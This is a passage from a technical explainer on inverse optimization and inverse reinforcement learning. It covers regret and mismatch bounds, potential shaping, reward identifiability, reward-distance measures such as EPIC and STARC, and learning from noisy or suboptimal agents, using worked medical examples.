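The early estimates probably made the overall average worse. The algorithm starts with equal weights on all the goods, and the first few estimates still considerably affect an average over only 100 rounds. The average over rounds with no regret leaves out the estimates that performed badly. A learner could identify most of the no-regret rounds without knowing c*, since it has no regret whenever its recommendation matches the agent's choice.

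The overall average performed worst of the three methods, although it is the only one that Bärmann and colleagues' theorem covers. The theorem limits the suboptimality loss, but the test measured regret, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

The test is encouraging evidence that a learned objective can work on new menus even though the estimated utilities are still some way from the true ones. But it is a single simulated instance, and the later budgets and prices came from the same random process as the earlier ones. It is therefore weak evidence about what customers would buy after a shop doubled the price of one product.

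### How often the prediction is wrong

The conversion argument doesn't cover the last estimate, which is the one most people would use. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi and colleagues prove a guarantee for this estimate when the learner always picks an objective from the consistent set. They assume that menus are independent draws from one distribution and that the agent always takes the single best action. The learner may use any fixed rule that selects a unique objective by minimising a convex function, such as the squared length of the weights.

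Their bound limits the *mismatch probability*, the chance that a new choice contradicts the estimate. After T observations, with probability at least 1 − β, it is at most

2(d + ln(1/β))/T.

For ten attributes, 1,000 patients and β = 5%, this is 2.6%. Averaged over possible training records, the mismatch probability is at most d/(T + 1), or about 1% in this example.

A leave-one-out argument explains the average. Suppose we leave out one of T + 1 patients at random and compute the estimate from the rest. The choice for the omitted patient can contradict this estimate only if including that patient would change it. In d dimensions, there are at most d choices whose removal would change the estimate computed from all T + 1 patients. (In the two-menu example, these are the two choices that set the limits at 45° and 63.4°.) Each patient is equally likely to be left out, so the chance of a contradiction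 is at most d/(T + 1).

The guarantee doesn't ensure low regret, because a choice counts as consistent with an estimate even if it only ties for best under that estimate. Fatemi and colleagues give an example with two dials, each set anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent always turns the first dial fully up, but turns the second fully down in one kind of situation and fully up in the other. An estimate that puts all its weight on the first dial is consistent with every choice, so its mismatch probability is zero. But all settings of the second dial tie under this estimate, so a learner that breaks ties badly can get that dial wrong every time, with a regret of 2 in each round.

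The incenter closes the loophole by requiring the observed action to beat every alternative by a margin. Fatemi and colleagues prove that the same bounds then apply to the recommendation itself if the consistent set has an interior. The consistent set always has an interior when menus are finite and have no ties for best under c*.

A wrong recommendation has a regret of at most 2 under the usual convention, so the expected regret on a new menu is at most 2d/(T + 1), or about 0.02 for d = 10 attributes and T = 1,000 patients. This is half the bound for a random pick among Gupta and colleagues' estimates. With more than 40 attributes, the random pick has the smaller bound, because its bound grows with √d rather than d.

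On random menus, the resident can also recompute the incenter after every patient. Adding up the bounds gives an expected total regret of at most about 2d(1 + ln(T/d)), which is 112 in the same example. This method therefore works when menus are random, although recomputing a centre every round can fail badly against an opponent.

### How tight these bounds are

For any learner, there is some distribution of menus on which the mismatch probability is at least of order d/T. Better bounds on regret may still be possible, since some of the mismatches may be near-ties, which add little regret.

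Fatemi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret, but only for rules that choose a corner of the consistent set, as minimising a linear function of the weights does. In their construction, doing nothing is always the agent's best choice, and each menu tests the estimate in a random direction. Exactly d past choices determine the corner, so the next menu rules it out with probability d/(T + 1), and each such mistake adds at least 1 to the regret. The expected total regret is therefore at least d ln((T + 1)/(d + 1)).

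They conclude that random menus are effectively as hard as adversarial ones for this class of rules. The conclusion doesn't extend to all learners, because on the same menus the total regret of Gupta and colleagues' learner stays below a fixed limit, while that of the corner rules grows without limit.

Fatemi and colleagues ran simulations with 5, 10 and 20 attributes, 15 actions per menu and up to 300 observations, and tested each estimate on 1,000 new menus. The mismatch rate fell roughly inversely with the number of observations, and the incenter did best in every case. Repeatedly correcting the most badly violated inequality takes less computation and did about as well as choosing the shortest consistent objective, though no theorem covers this method yet.

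### When the patients change

The guarantees for random menus weaken quickly if the new hospital has different patients. If no kind of menu is more than k times as common there as it was during training, the expected regret can be up to k times as large. If children made up 1% of the patients in training and the resident then works in a children's ward, k may be 100, and the bound of 0.02 becomes 2, which is no guarantee. The same problem arises when engineers move a learned reward to a new environment.

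Before acting on a new menu, the resident can at least compute the largest regret that any consistent objective of length one would allow. In the two-menu example, if the next menu is {(1.5, 0), (0, 1)}, recommending (1.5, 0) could lose up to 0.22 and recommending (0, 1) up to 0.35. The resident can then take the safer option or, if 0.22 is too much to risk, ask a senior colleague.

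## Does the argument hold for agents that act over many steps?

A doctor who treats a chronic illness makes a decision at every visit, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is inverse optimization for agents whose choices affect the situations they face later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Kalman asked whether someone could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller.

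The argument for regret still holds when agents act over many steps, because we can treat an agent's whole policy as a single choice. The argument against parameter error also becomes stronger, because even more objectives fit the same behaviour.

### A policy as a single choice

A *Markov decision process* has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. It also has a starting state (which may be random), a *reward* for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent follows a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

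Suppose the reward in state s is c*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's attributes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the weights are the same at every step, so they can come out of the sum. The value of a policy π is

E[Σ γ^t c*·φ(s_t)] = c*·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = c*·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the expected discounted total of each attribute under policy π. It replaces the action x, and the menu becomes the set of vectors μ(π) that some policy can achieve. If the agent follows π* and the learner recommends π̂, the regret is c*·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)), which is again a difference of two inner products.

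For example, let the attributes be a patient's health and comfort each day, with c* = (0.6, 0.8), ĉ = (0.8, 0.6) and γ = 0.9. A daily drug gives (0.4, 0.8) every day. An operation gives (0, 0) on the first day and (1, 0.4) on every later day.

| Policy | Discounted totals | Value under c* | Value under ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily drug | (4, 8) | 8.80 | 8.00 |
| Operation | (9, 3.6) | 8.28 | 9.36 |

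The attending prescribes the drug, the resident recommends the operation, and the regret is 0.52.

Multiplying the totals by 1 − γ turns them into weighted averages, (0.4, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.36), which have length at most one. Gupta and colleagues' bound of 13√d then applies to any sequence of decision processes, provided the learner observes the agent's totals after each one. In the original units, the bound is ten times as large. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion policies that don't randomise, but the bound depends only on d. The learner needs only a method for finding the best policy under given weights.

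In principle, linearity is not a restriction here, because when there are finitely many states, any reward that depends on the state is linear in the expected discounted number of visits to each one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses these visit counts as the attributes. The disadvantage is that d grows with the number of states.

### Zero rewards and potential shaping

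All the ambiguities of one-step choices remain when an agent acts over many steps. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere. If rewards can depend on the action, they also include a reward of 1 for doing what the expert did in each state and 0 for anything else. A reward of this second kind can explain any behaviour, but the explanation doesn't carry over to other settings.

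Acting over time adds another ambiguity, *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Suppose an ill patient can have an operation, which leads to a stay on the ward and then home, or take a drug and go straight home. Once home, the patient stays there with no further reward. Let γ = 0.9, and give the states "ill", "ward" and "home" potentials of 4, 10 and 0.

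| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (ill to ward) | −2 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 |
| Discharge (ward to home) | 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |
| Drug (ill to home) | 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −3 |

Shaping has reversed the sign of every reward, but the operation is still better than the drug by 1.5. Under the original reward, the operation is worth −2 + 0.9·5 = 2.5 and the drug is worth 1. Under the shaped reward, the operation is worth 3 − 0.9·5 = −1.5 and the drug is worth −3.

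Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the short proof. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term on the right shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal.

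Shaping acts like an attribute that all the options on a menu share. It has one free number for each state, so the reward in a process with 1,000 states can change in 1,000 directions without affecting behaviour. If the reward depends on only a few known attributes, no choice of weights would produce most of these changes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced shaping as a way to speed up learning by rewarding progress. They also proved that adding any reward that doesn't come from a potential, a function that assigns a value to each state, can make the wrong policy optimal in some process. They trace some well-known "bugs" to such rewards. For instance, a hospital that earned a bonus for every admission could profit from discharging patients and readmitting them. If the bonus came from a potential, the hospital would have to repay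 it when the patient left, with interest to offset the discounting.

### How much each kind of data leaves open

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every process with the same discount factor. In a single known process, other changes to the reward preserve them too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these changes and works out which of them each kind of data leaves undetermined.

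*S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for different next states while keeping their expected value the same. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients, and the reward is 2 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Rewards of −98 for a cure and 100 otherwise have the same average of 1, so they lead to the same policy. A broader class, the *optimality-preserving* transformations, includes every change that leaves the same actions optimal in each state, however much it changes the margins between actions.

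With unlimited data, these ambiguities remain:

| What the learner observes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The expected total reward after each action in each state | S′-redistribution |
| The policy of an agent that randomises in a known way | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| All the optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
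| Noisy comparisons between complete runs | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | The same, and the scale of the reward |

The noisy comparisons do so well because the model assumes a known form of noise, in which people make fewer errors when the difference in value is large, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. Noiseless comparisons give only the order of the runs, which isn't enough to tell whether a gamble between two runs is better than a third. If three runs are worth 0, 1 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and the best is better than the middle one. If they are worth 0, 1 and 1.5, the order is the same but the gamble is worse.

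Most of these data sources are still enough to find an optimal policy in the process the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random.

The original and redistributed rewards can have very different expected values if the process changes. Suppose the same drug cures 90% of patients at another hospital. Its expected reward there is 1.8 under the original reward but −78.2 under the redistributed one. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two processes, even slightly. Whatever expected values one chooses for those actions in the new process, some reward that fits the original data will produce them. The result requires rewards that may depend on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot be redistributed among next states.

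### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng avoid the ambiguity by matching the expert's attribute totals instead of the reward. If a policy's totals are within ε of the expert's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that its value is within ε of the expert's under any weights of length at most one. That includes c*, whatever it is. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its totals.
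2. Find the weights, of length at most one, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy under these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies on the list to get as close as possible to the expert's totals. It chooses one at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

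Suppose an expert doctor gives drug A to 60% of patients and drug B to the rest. The drugs have totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the expert's totals are (0.6, 0.4). If the learner starts with drug A, the weights (−0.71, 0.71) give the expert the largest margin, 0.57. Drug B is the best policy under those weights. No weights make the expert better than both drugs, so the algorithm stops and mixes the two policies 60 to 40.

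This mixture is exactly as good as the expert's policy under every possible objective. But if both drugs are optimal for this doctor, the two hidden weights must be equal, so the only weights the algorithm computed are 90° away from the true ones.

The expert doesn't have to be optimal, because the guarantee is only that the learner will do about as well as the expert. But the learner needs good estimates of the expert's totals. With ten attributes, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 12,000 recorded runs to get within 1 of the expert, when the largest possible total is 10. The guarantee also applies only to the process in which the expert acted. A learner that has matched a doctor's totals on one ward has no objective to use on another ward, where different totals are achievable.

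### Repeated tasks

Amin and colleagues study a learner, such as a self-driving car, that must generalise to new tasks. Each task has a known reward R_t, such as one for parking successfully, but the human also cares about unstated principles such as courtesy to other drivers. These principles are the hidden objective c*, which stays the same across tasks. The human maximises c* + R_t, and the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's regret is at most ε, the human accepts it. Otherwise, the human counts a mistake and demonstrates an optimal policy.

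The learner encloses the remaining objectives in an ellipsoid and uses its centre as the estimate. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the other half in a new, smaller one. As with the centroid method, the volume can't shrink forever. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

or about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. No learner can guarantee fewer than order d ln(1/ε). A finite limit is possible here, although it was impossible for mismatched actions on arbitrary menus, because near-ties no longer count as mistakes.

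The newer regret bounds also apply to this problem. The known reward R_t cancels from the total loss, which is still (ĉ − c*)·(x̂ − x), so Gupta and colleagues' learner works unchanged. Weights between −1 and 1 can have a length of √d, which raises its regret limit to 12.75d. Each mistake adds more than ε, so the learner can make at most 12.75d/ε mistakes. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 12,750, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid. When ε is very small, the ellipsoid's limit is lower because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

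In practice, people demonstrate single runs rather than whole policies. Amin and colleagues have the human start the demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. Single runs are noisy, so the learner collects a batch of them before each update, and the limit on mistakes rises to roughly d²/ε².

A learner that can choose the tasks can identify c*, as with one-step menus. Amin and colleagues let the human either stay in a state forever or move to a reference state whose total reward is zero. The choice shows whether c* + R_t is positive in that state, so the learner can halve the range of possible rewards with each task by adjusting R_t. One task can test every state at once, and ten tasks determine every state's reward to within 0.001.

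The learner can also infer the scale of c*, because the human trades c* off against the known task rewards. Amin and colleagues prove that if rewards depend only on the state, the only change that doesn't affect behaviour in any task is adding the same constant to the reward in every state.

### Recovery from two environments

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the agent randomises in a known way. Their agent maximises its reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking that action and continuing optimally. The action frequencies therefore show exactly how much the actions differ in value, not just which actions are better.

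One environment is still not enough. For any function v of the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(expected v at the next state).

The observations don't restrict v. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n of the reward values remain free.

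Observing choices under a second discount factor can help identify the reward. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the doctor in the shaping example operates on about 82% of patients, so the operation must be better by 1.5. Suppose another doctor has the same rewards and λ but discounts the future more, with γ = 0.5. The operation is then worse by 0.5, and this doctor operates on 38% of patients. Lowering γ by 0.4 lowered the operation's advantage by 2, so the reward for discharge must be 2/0.4 = 5. The shaped reward, by contrast, predicts that the second doctor will operate on 97% of patients.

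These data still don't fully determine the reward. The patient is never ill a second time, so adding the same amount to the first-step rewards of both treatments doesn't change the choices. Cao and colleagues state a condition on the two environments that rules out such cases, and prove that the reward is then identified up to a constant. The analyst has to know λ, which sets the scale of the reward.

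They also warn that the result can be sensitive to estimation errors when the two environments are too similar. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the measured change shifts the estimated discharge reward by 0.25. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the same error would shift it by 10.

### When a reward fits the data but leads to high regret

If the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward, optimising that reward in the same process can cause regret only if another policy ties with the expert's. Gleave and colleagues give a simple example of how regret can arise when the process changes. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The learned policy correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred state. The usual test, training a policy on the learned reward and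 watching what it does, can't reveal this error while A is available.

Accuracy on average is an even weaker guarantee, because the reward can fail without any change in the environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a test set checks the reward only on the distribution the test data came from, and optimising the reward changes that distribution.

Suppose the standard treatment has a reward of 1 per step, and the learned reward is correct about it. Another treatment, used in one recorded step in 1,000, has a true reward of −3 but a learned reward of 2. The average error over the recorded steps is only 0.005, but the best policy under the learned reward uses the bad treatment at every step. Its regret is 4 per step, or 40 in total with γ = 0.9. An optimal expert's choices would have prevented this, because avoiding the treatment implies that it isn't better than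 the standard one, which ratings of individual steps don't imply.

### Distances between rewards

Researchers who test learning methods in simulations know the true reward and would like to measure directly how far the learned reward is from it. This distance should ignore differences that don't matter. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this requires a *pseudometric*, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can be zero between two different rewards.

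Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It converts each reward R to a standard form,

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions drawn independently. Any shaping terms cancel in this form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so the distance between the original and shaped rewards of the ill patient would be zero.

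EPIC also gives a bound on regret. Suppose no step is more than K times as common under the optimal policies for the true and learned rewards as it is in the sample. The regret of optimising the learned reward is then at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the true reward times the EPIC distance. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, so it is useful when the environment may change, but it is very loose. With ten states, four actions and a uniform sample, K can be 400. If γ = 0.9 and every true reward is 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 20 anyway, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003.

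Another drawback of EPIC's independence from the environment is that it compares rewards even on steps that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps, because the steps lie outside the training data. Their alternative, DARD, takes the transition probabilities into account, but they don't prove a regret bound for it.

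Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define *STARC*, a family of distances between reward functions in a given environment. To compute one, they remove potential shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward, rescale what is left to a standard size, and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The researchers also prove that worst-case regret, as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies, is between L and U times the distance, for some positive constants L and U. EPIC has no such lower bound, since it can be positive for rewards that rank all policies identically.

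This is because every STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards after removing the directions in which all policies have the same total. A STARC distance is therefore a corrected form of parameter error, without the differences in scale and shared attributes that made the original misleading. The angle controls worst-case regret here much as it did for one-step menus.

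However, this worst case is stricter than the regret in the rest of the theory. It covers a change from one policy to any other that scores at least as high under the learned reward, not only a change to the optimal policy. Suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the user, and the learned values are 1, 0 and 0.5. A is best under both rewards, so fully optimising the learned one gives zero regret. But the rewards are 60° apart after subtracting their averages. Splitting time equally between A and B has the same learned value as always choosing C, yet switching from the first policy to the second lowers the value to the user by 0.75. The stricter measure makes sense if training may stop before it reaches the optimum. If training always reaches the optimum and the environment never changes, a large STARC distance may be harmless.

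In simulations, STARC distances predicted even the ordinary regret of optimal policies fairly well. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random processes with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Choosing the best norms for that version raised the correlation to 0.87.

In larger environments, the distance between rewards has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been zero but was estimated at 0.90. The estimate for a reward with the opposite sign was 1.71, and those for the other two rewards fell in between, in the expected order. Noise adds to the estimated distance rather than cancelling out, so these estimates can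 rank candidate rewards but can't show that any of them is close enough to the true reward to guarantee low regret.

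## What if the observed choices are not optimal?

An attending physician at the end of a night shift may order the wrong drug, and even a rested one may settle for a treatment that is good enough. This makes "regret" ambiguous, because the agent's choice may not be the best available option.

### Two benchmarks

One can compare the recommendation x̂_t with the action x_t that the agent took, or with a best action x*_t on the same menu:

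regret against the actual choice = sum of c*·(x_t − x̂_t),

regret against the best action = sum of c*·(x*_t − x̂_t).

The two are equal if the agent always optimises. Otherwise they differ by Δ, the sum of c*·(x*_t − x_t), which is the value the agent loses through its own mistakes.

Suppose c* = (0.6, 0.8) and the menu {(1, 0), (0, 1)} comes up ten times. The agent takes (0, 1) every time except in round 5, when it takes (1, 0) by mistake, so Δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

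| Learner | Regret against the actual choice | Regret against the best action | Regret in rounds where the agent did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends (0, 1) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends (0, 1) at first, then repeats the agent's last choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always recommends (1, 0) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The learner that always recommends (0, 1) does better than the agent, so its regret against the actual choice is negative. The learner that repeats the last choice gains 0.2 when the agent slips and loses 0.2 when it copies the slip a round later. These cancel, so some results include only the rounds in which the agent did better than the learner, as in the last column.

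If nothing restricts the agent's mistakes, no learner can guarantee low regret against the best action. Sakaue and colleagues give the example of an agent whose actions are always zero. If the menu is always {(1, 0), (0, 0), (−1, 0)} and the agent always takes (0, 0), the observed choices are the same whether c* is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and under one of them the learner must fall short of the best action by at least 1 per round on average. Sakaue and colleagues therefore measure regret against the agent's actual choice. A learner with low regret then does nearly as well as the agent, so it is nearly optimal if the agent is.

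### Guarantees that don't need an optimal agent

Gradient descent's bound of 4√T on regret measured against the agent's actual choices holds for any agent. The proof bounds the sum of the total losses without assuming that the agent chooses optimally, and the total loss is at least the regret whatever the agent chooses.

The learner never uses c*, so the bound holds simultaneously for every objective of length at most one. The sum of the differences x_t − x̂_t therefore has length at most 4√T. After 10,000 patients, the average attributes of the resident's recommendations are within 0.04 of the average attributes of the attending's choices, much as in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. If the agent always takes (0, 0), the learner may alternate between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which average to (0, 0).

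The bounds that don't grow with T need a slightly stronger assumption. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof uses the agent's optimality only to ensure that its action is at least as good, under c*, as the recommended one. Their bound of order d, and Gupta and colleagues' bound of 13√d, therefore hold even for an attending who never chooses optimally, as long as the attending's choice is never worse than the resident's suggestion.

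That condition is natural if the attending sees the recommendation first and overrides it only with a better treatment, as users do in Shivaswamy and Joachims' coactive learning. If the attending chooses independently, it becomes harder to meet as the resident improves. Once the resident recommends the best treatment, any mistake by the attending violates the condition.

### Small errors that never stop

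For an agent that keeps making small mistakes, Sakaue and colleagues prove a bound of order

d ln T + √(Δ d ln T).

With Δ = 0, this is the bound for their online Newton step with a perfect agent. The proof of that bound relied on q_t² ≤ B q_t, where q_t is the total loss of round t and B is its largest possible value, but this fails if q_t is negative. A bad choice by the agent can make q_t negative, though never by more than e_t, the value the agent lost in that round. In every round, then,

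q_t² ≤ B q_t + 2B e_t.

Since the e_t add up to Δ, the rest of that proof now gives, for any step size η up to 1/(5B) and some constant A,

0.8 · (sum of q_t) ≤ (A d ln T)/η + 2ηBΔ.

With the largest step size, 1/(5B), the last term is 0.4Δ, so the bound grows in proportion to the agent's mistakes. A smaller step reduces that term but increases the other one. The best step size makes both terms of order √(Δ d ln T), but choosing it requires knowing Δ. Sakaue and colleagues instead use MetaGrad, which runs online Newton steps at about ln T step sizes in parallel and averages their estimates, giving more weight to those that have done well.

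Suppose an agent with ten attributes loses 0.01 in each of a million rounds, so that Δ is 10,000. Without constants, the bound is about 1,300, so the learner would fall short of the best action by about 0.0113 per round, only slightly more than the agent's 0.01. Gradient descent's bound for the same run is 4,000, so whether there is an improvement, and how large it is, depends on the constants.

### Occasional gross errors

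An agent may instead be reliable except for a few terrible choices, or someone may have tampered with part of the record. In the cutting-plane game, the payment r_t = (c* − p_t)·v_t is never negative if the opponent follows the rules. Cai and colleagues let the opponent break the rules, as long as the negative payments total at most C in absolute value. On the ward, a payment can be negative only if the attending's choice was worse than the resident's recommendation. Its absolute value is then at most the difference in value between the two actions, divided by the distance between them.

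Cai and colleagues show that a version of their learner with smaller steps keeps the sum of the positive payments below 14d + 6C. The learner needs an upper bound on C in advance because its stretches of the metric are permanent, which limits how far its estimate can move in total. Otherwise, an opponent could use false answers to push the estimate away from c* until it can no longer move far enough to return, then answer honestly while the learner loses the same amount in every round.

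Gupta and colleagues' learner removes old stretches, and they report a bound of order √d + C even if the learner doesn't know C. Only one step of their proof changes. Ignoring terms that don't depend on r_t, making and later removing a stretch raises the squared distance to c* by at most α|r_t|, and the move before it changes that distance by −2αr_t. The total is at most −αr_t if r_t is positive, as before, but can be 3α|r_t| if r_t is negative. This adds 3αC to the final inequality, so the regret in rounds where the agent did better is at most 12.75√d + 6C. For ten attributes and C = 5, that is about 70, compared with 40 for an optimal agent.

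When regret counts only those rounds, no learner can guarantee regret below order √d + C. C grows in proportion to T if an agent makes mistakes at a steady rate, so this guarantee is most useful when mistakes are rare. The bound with √Δ can be smaller because rounds in which the learner did better than the agent can offset the others.

On M-convex menus, the learner can sometimes detect a bad choice from its list of which attributes rank above which. Oki and Sakaue assume here that all the weights are different. If the choices imply that a ranks above b, b above c, and c above a, at least one choice wasn't optimal, and the learner starts again with an empty list. Each restart requires a bad choice, so N bad choices cause at most N restarts, and the regret for d attributes is of order (N + 1) d ln d. With ten attributes, the learner makes at most about 33 mistakes with each list, so five bad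 choices could lead to about 200 mistakes in total.

| Result | Measure of the agent's errors | Rounds that count | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None needed | All | √T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | Δ, the value lost | All | d ln T + √(Δ d ln T) |
| Cai and colleagues, agent never worse than the recommendation | None needed | All | d |
| Cai and colleagues, corrupted feedback | C, with a known upper limit | Those where the agent did better | d + C |
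| Gupta and colleagues, corrupted feedback | C, unknown | Those where the agent did better | √d + C |
| Oki and Sakaue, M-convex menus | N, the number of bad choices | All | (N + 1) d ln d |

Every result in the table uses the actual choice as its benchmark. Adding Δ to any of the bounds gives a bound on regret against the best action.

### Random noise can mislead the suboptimality loss

Whether random errors in the observed choices average out as data accumulate depends on which loss the learner minimises.

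Suppose an agent with c* = (0.6, 0.8) takes the wrong option 10% of the time. In 19 rounds out of 20, the menu is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, and in the other it is {(1.2, 0), (0, 1)}. The best choice is always (0, 1). These are the expected totals over 20 rounds:

| Estimate | Suboptimality loss | Action-prediction loss | Regret against the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the true objective | 0.388 | 4.04 | 0 |
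| (0.7, 0.714) | 0.140 | 6.00 | 0.08 |

The suboptimality loss is much lower for the wrong estimate. Under (0.7, 0.714), the options on the common menu have almost the same value, so the agent's slips there add very little loss. This reduces the loss by more than the estimate's error on the rare menu increases it. Among non-negative weights of length one, the loss is lowest where the two weights are exactly equal, and more data of this kind won't change that. Near-ties don't lower the action-prediction loss, which is lowest for estimates, including c*, that predict the agent's more frequent choice on each menu.

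Sakaue and colleagues prove that, for random data, the expected suboptimality loss of MetaGrad's average estimate exceeds that of c* by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. In the same example, the estimate (0.7, 0.714) satisfies this guarantee because its loss is below that of c*, but it still recommends the wrong option on the rare menu.

Measured by regret, though, the error is small. The agent's mistakes lose 0.388 per 20 rounds, so a learner that uses (0.7, 0.714) does better than the agent. The exact minimiser is riskier because it creates a tie on the common menu, so a learner that uses it could lose another 0.2 each time that menu appears.

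### Consistent estimates and their price

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* assumes that each record is an optimal decision plus noise with mean zero. It proves that two established methods are inconsistent, so their estimates can converge to incorrect values. One minimises the optimality-condition residual, and the other minimises the violation of a variational inequality, which for a linear objective is the suboptimality loss. Both methods measure how far the recorded decision is from optimal in value, but the noise is added to the decision itself.

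Minimising the squared distance between recorded and predicted decisions is consistent if the decisions can identify the parameter, ties have probability zero, and certain other conditions hold.

In one simulation, a person divided one unit between two uses with diminishing returns. The true weight on one use relative to the other was 1, and the analyst knew it was between 0.5 and 2. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 observations, a consistent method was off by 0.03 on average and both inconsistent methods by 0.50, the same error as always reporting the lower limit.

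The difference also appeared in real thermostat settings from a building at Berkeley, where occupants traded comfort against energy use. With 1,000 observations, the mean squared prediction error, in degrees Fahrenheit squared, was 1.31 for the consistent method and about 2.2 for the other two. The consistent method did better with 10 observations than the other two did with 1,000.

However, minimising the squared distance is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and the paper recommends its enumeration method only for up to four or five unknown parameters. Consistency also doesn't guarantee low regret on a limited sample, as Li and colleagues' simulations of the smoothing method showed.

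Dong and colleagues apply the action-prediction loss online. Their "regret" compares the learner's sum of squared distances with that of the best fixed estimate in hindsight, and uses neither of the two benchmarks above. They prove that this regret is of order √T and that the average loss approaches the variance of the noise. In a simulation with ten products and independent errors of up to 0.25 in each quantity, the average loss settled at this variance, 0.208. The proof requires a strongly curved objective, so it doesn't cover the resident's linear objective.

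### What the frequency of errors can reveal

Noise can also help the learner. As with Cao and colleagues' randomising agent, the frequency of each choice can show how much the options differ in value. With two options, that model becomes *logit choice*, in which the agent takes option a over option b with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(c*·a − c*·b)/λ)),

where λ sets the amount of noise. The logarithm of the odds of choosing a is then (c*·a − c*·b)/λ.

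Take c* = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.1:

| Menu | Difference in value | Frequency of the better choice | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| {(1, 0), (0, 1)} | 0.2 | 88.1% | 2 |
| {(2, 0), (0, 1)} | 0.4 | 98.2% | 4 |

These frequencies give the learner two equations, c₂ − c₁ = 2λ and 2c₁ − c₂ = 4λ. Solving them gives c₁ = 6λ and c₂ = 8λ, which is the exact direction of c*. If the learner knows λ, it also gets the scale. A perfect agent's choices from the same menus only place the direction between 45° and 63.4°, however often the menus come up.

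The learner needs many observations, especially where errors are rare. With 1,000 choices from each menu, the standard error of the estimated difference in value is about 0.01 on the first menu and 0.024 on the second.

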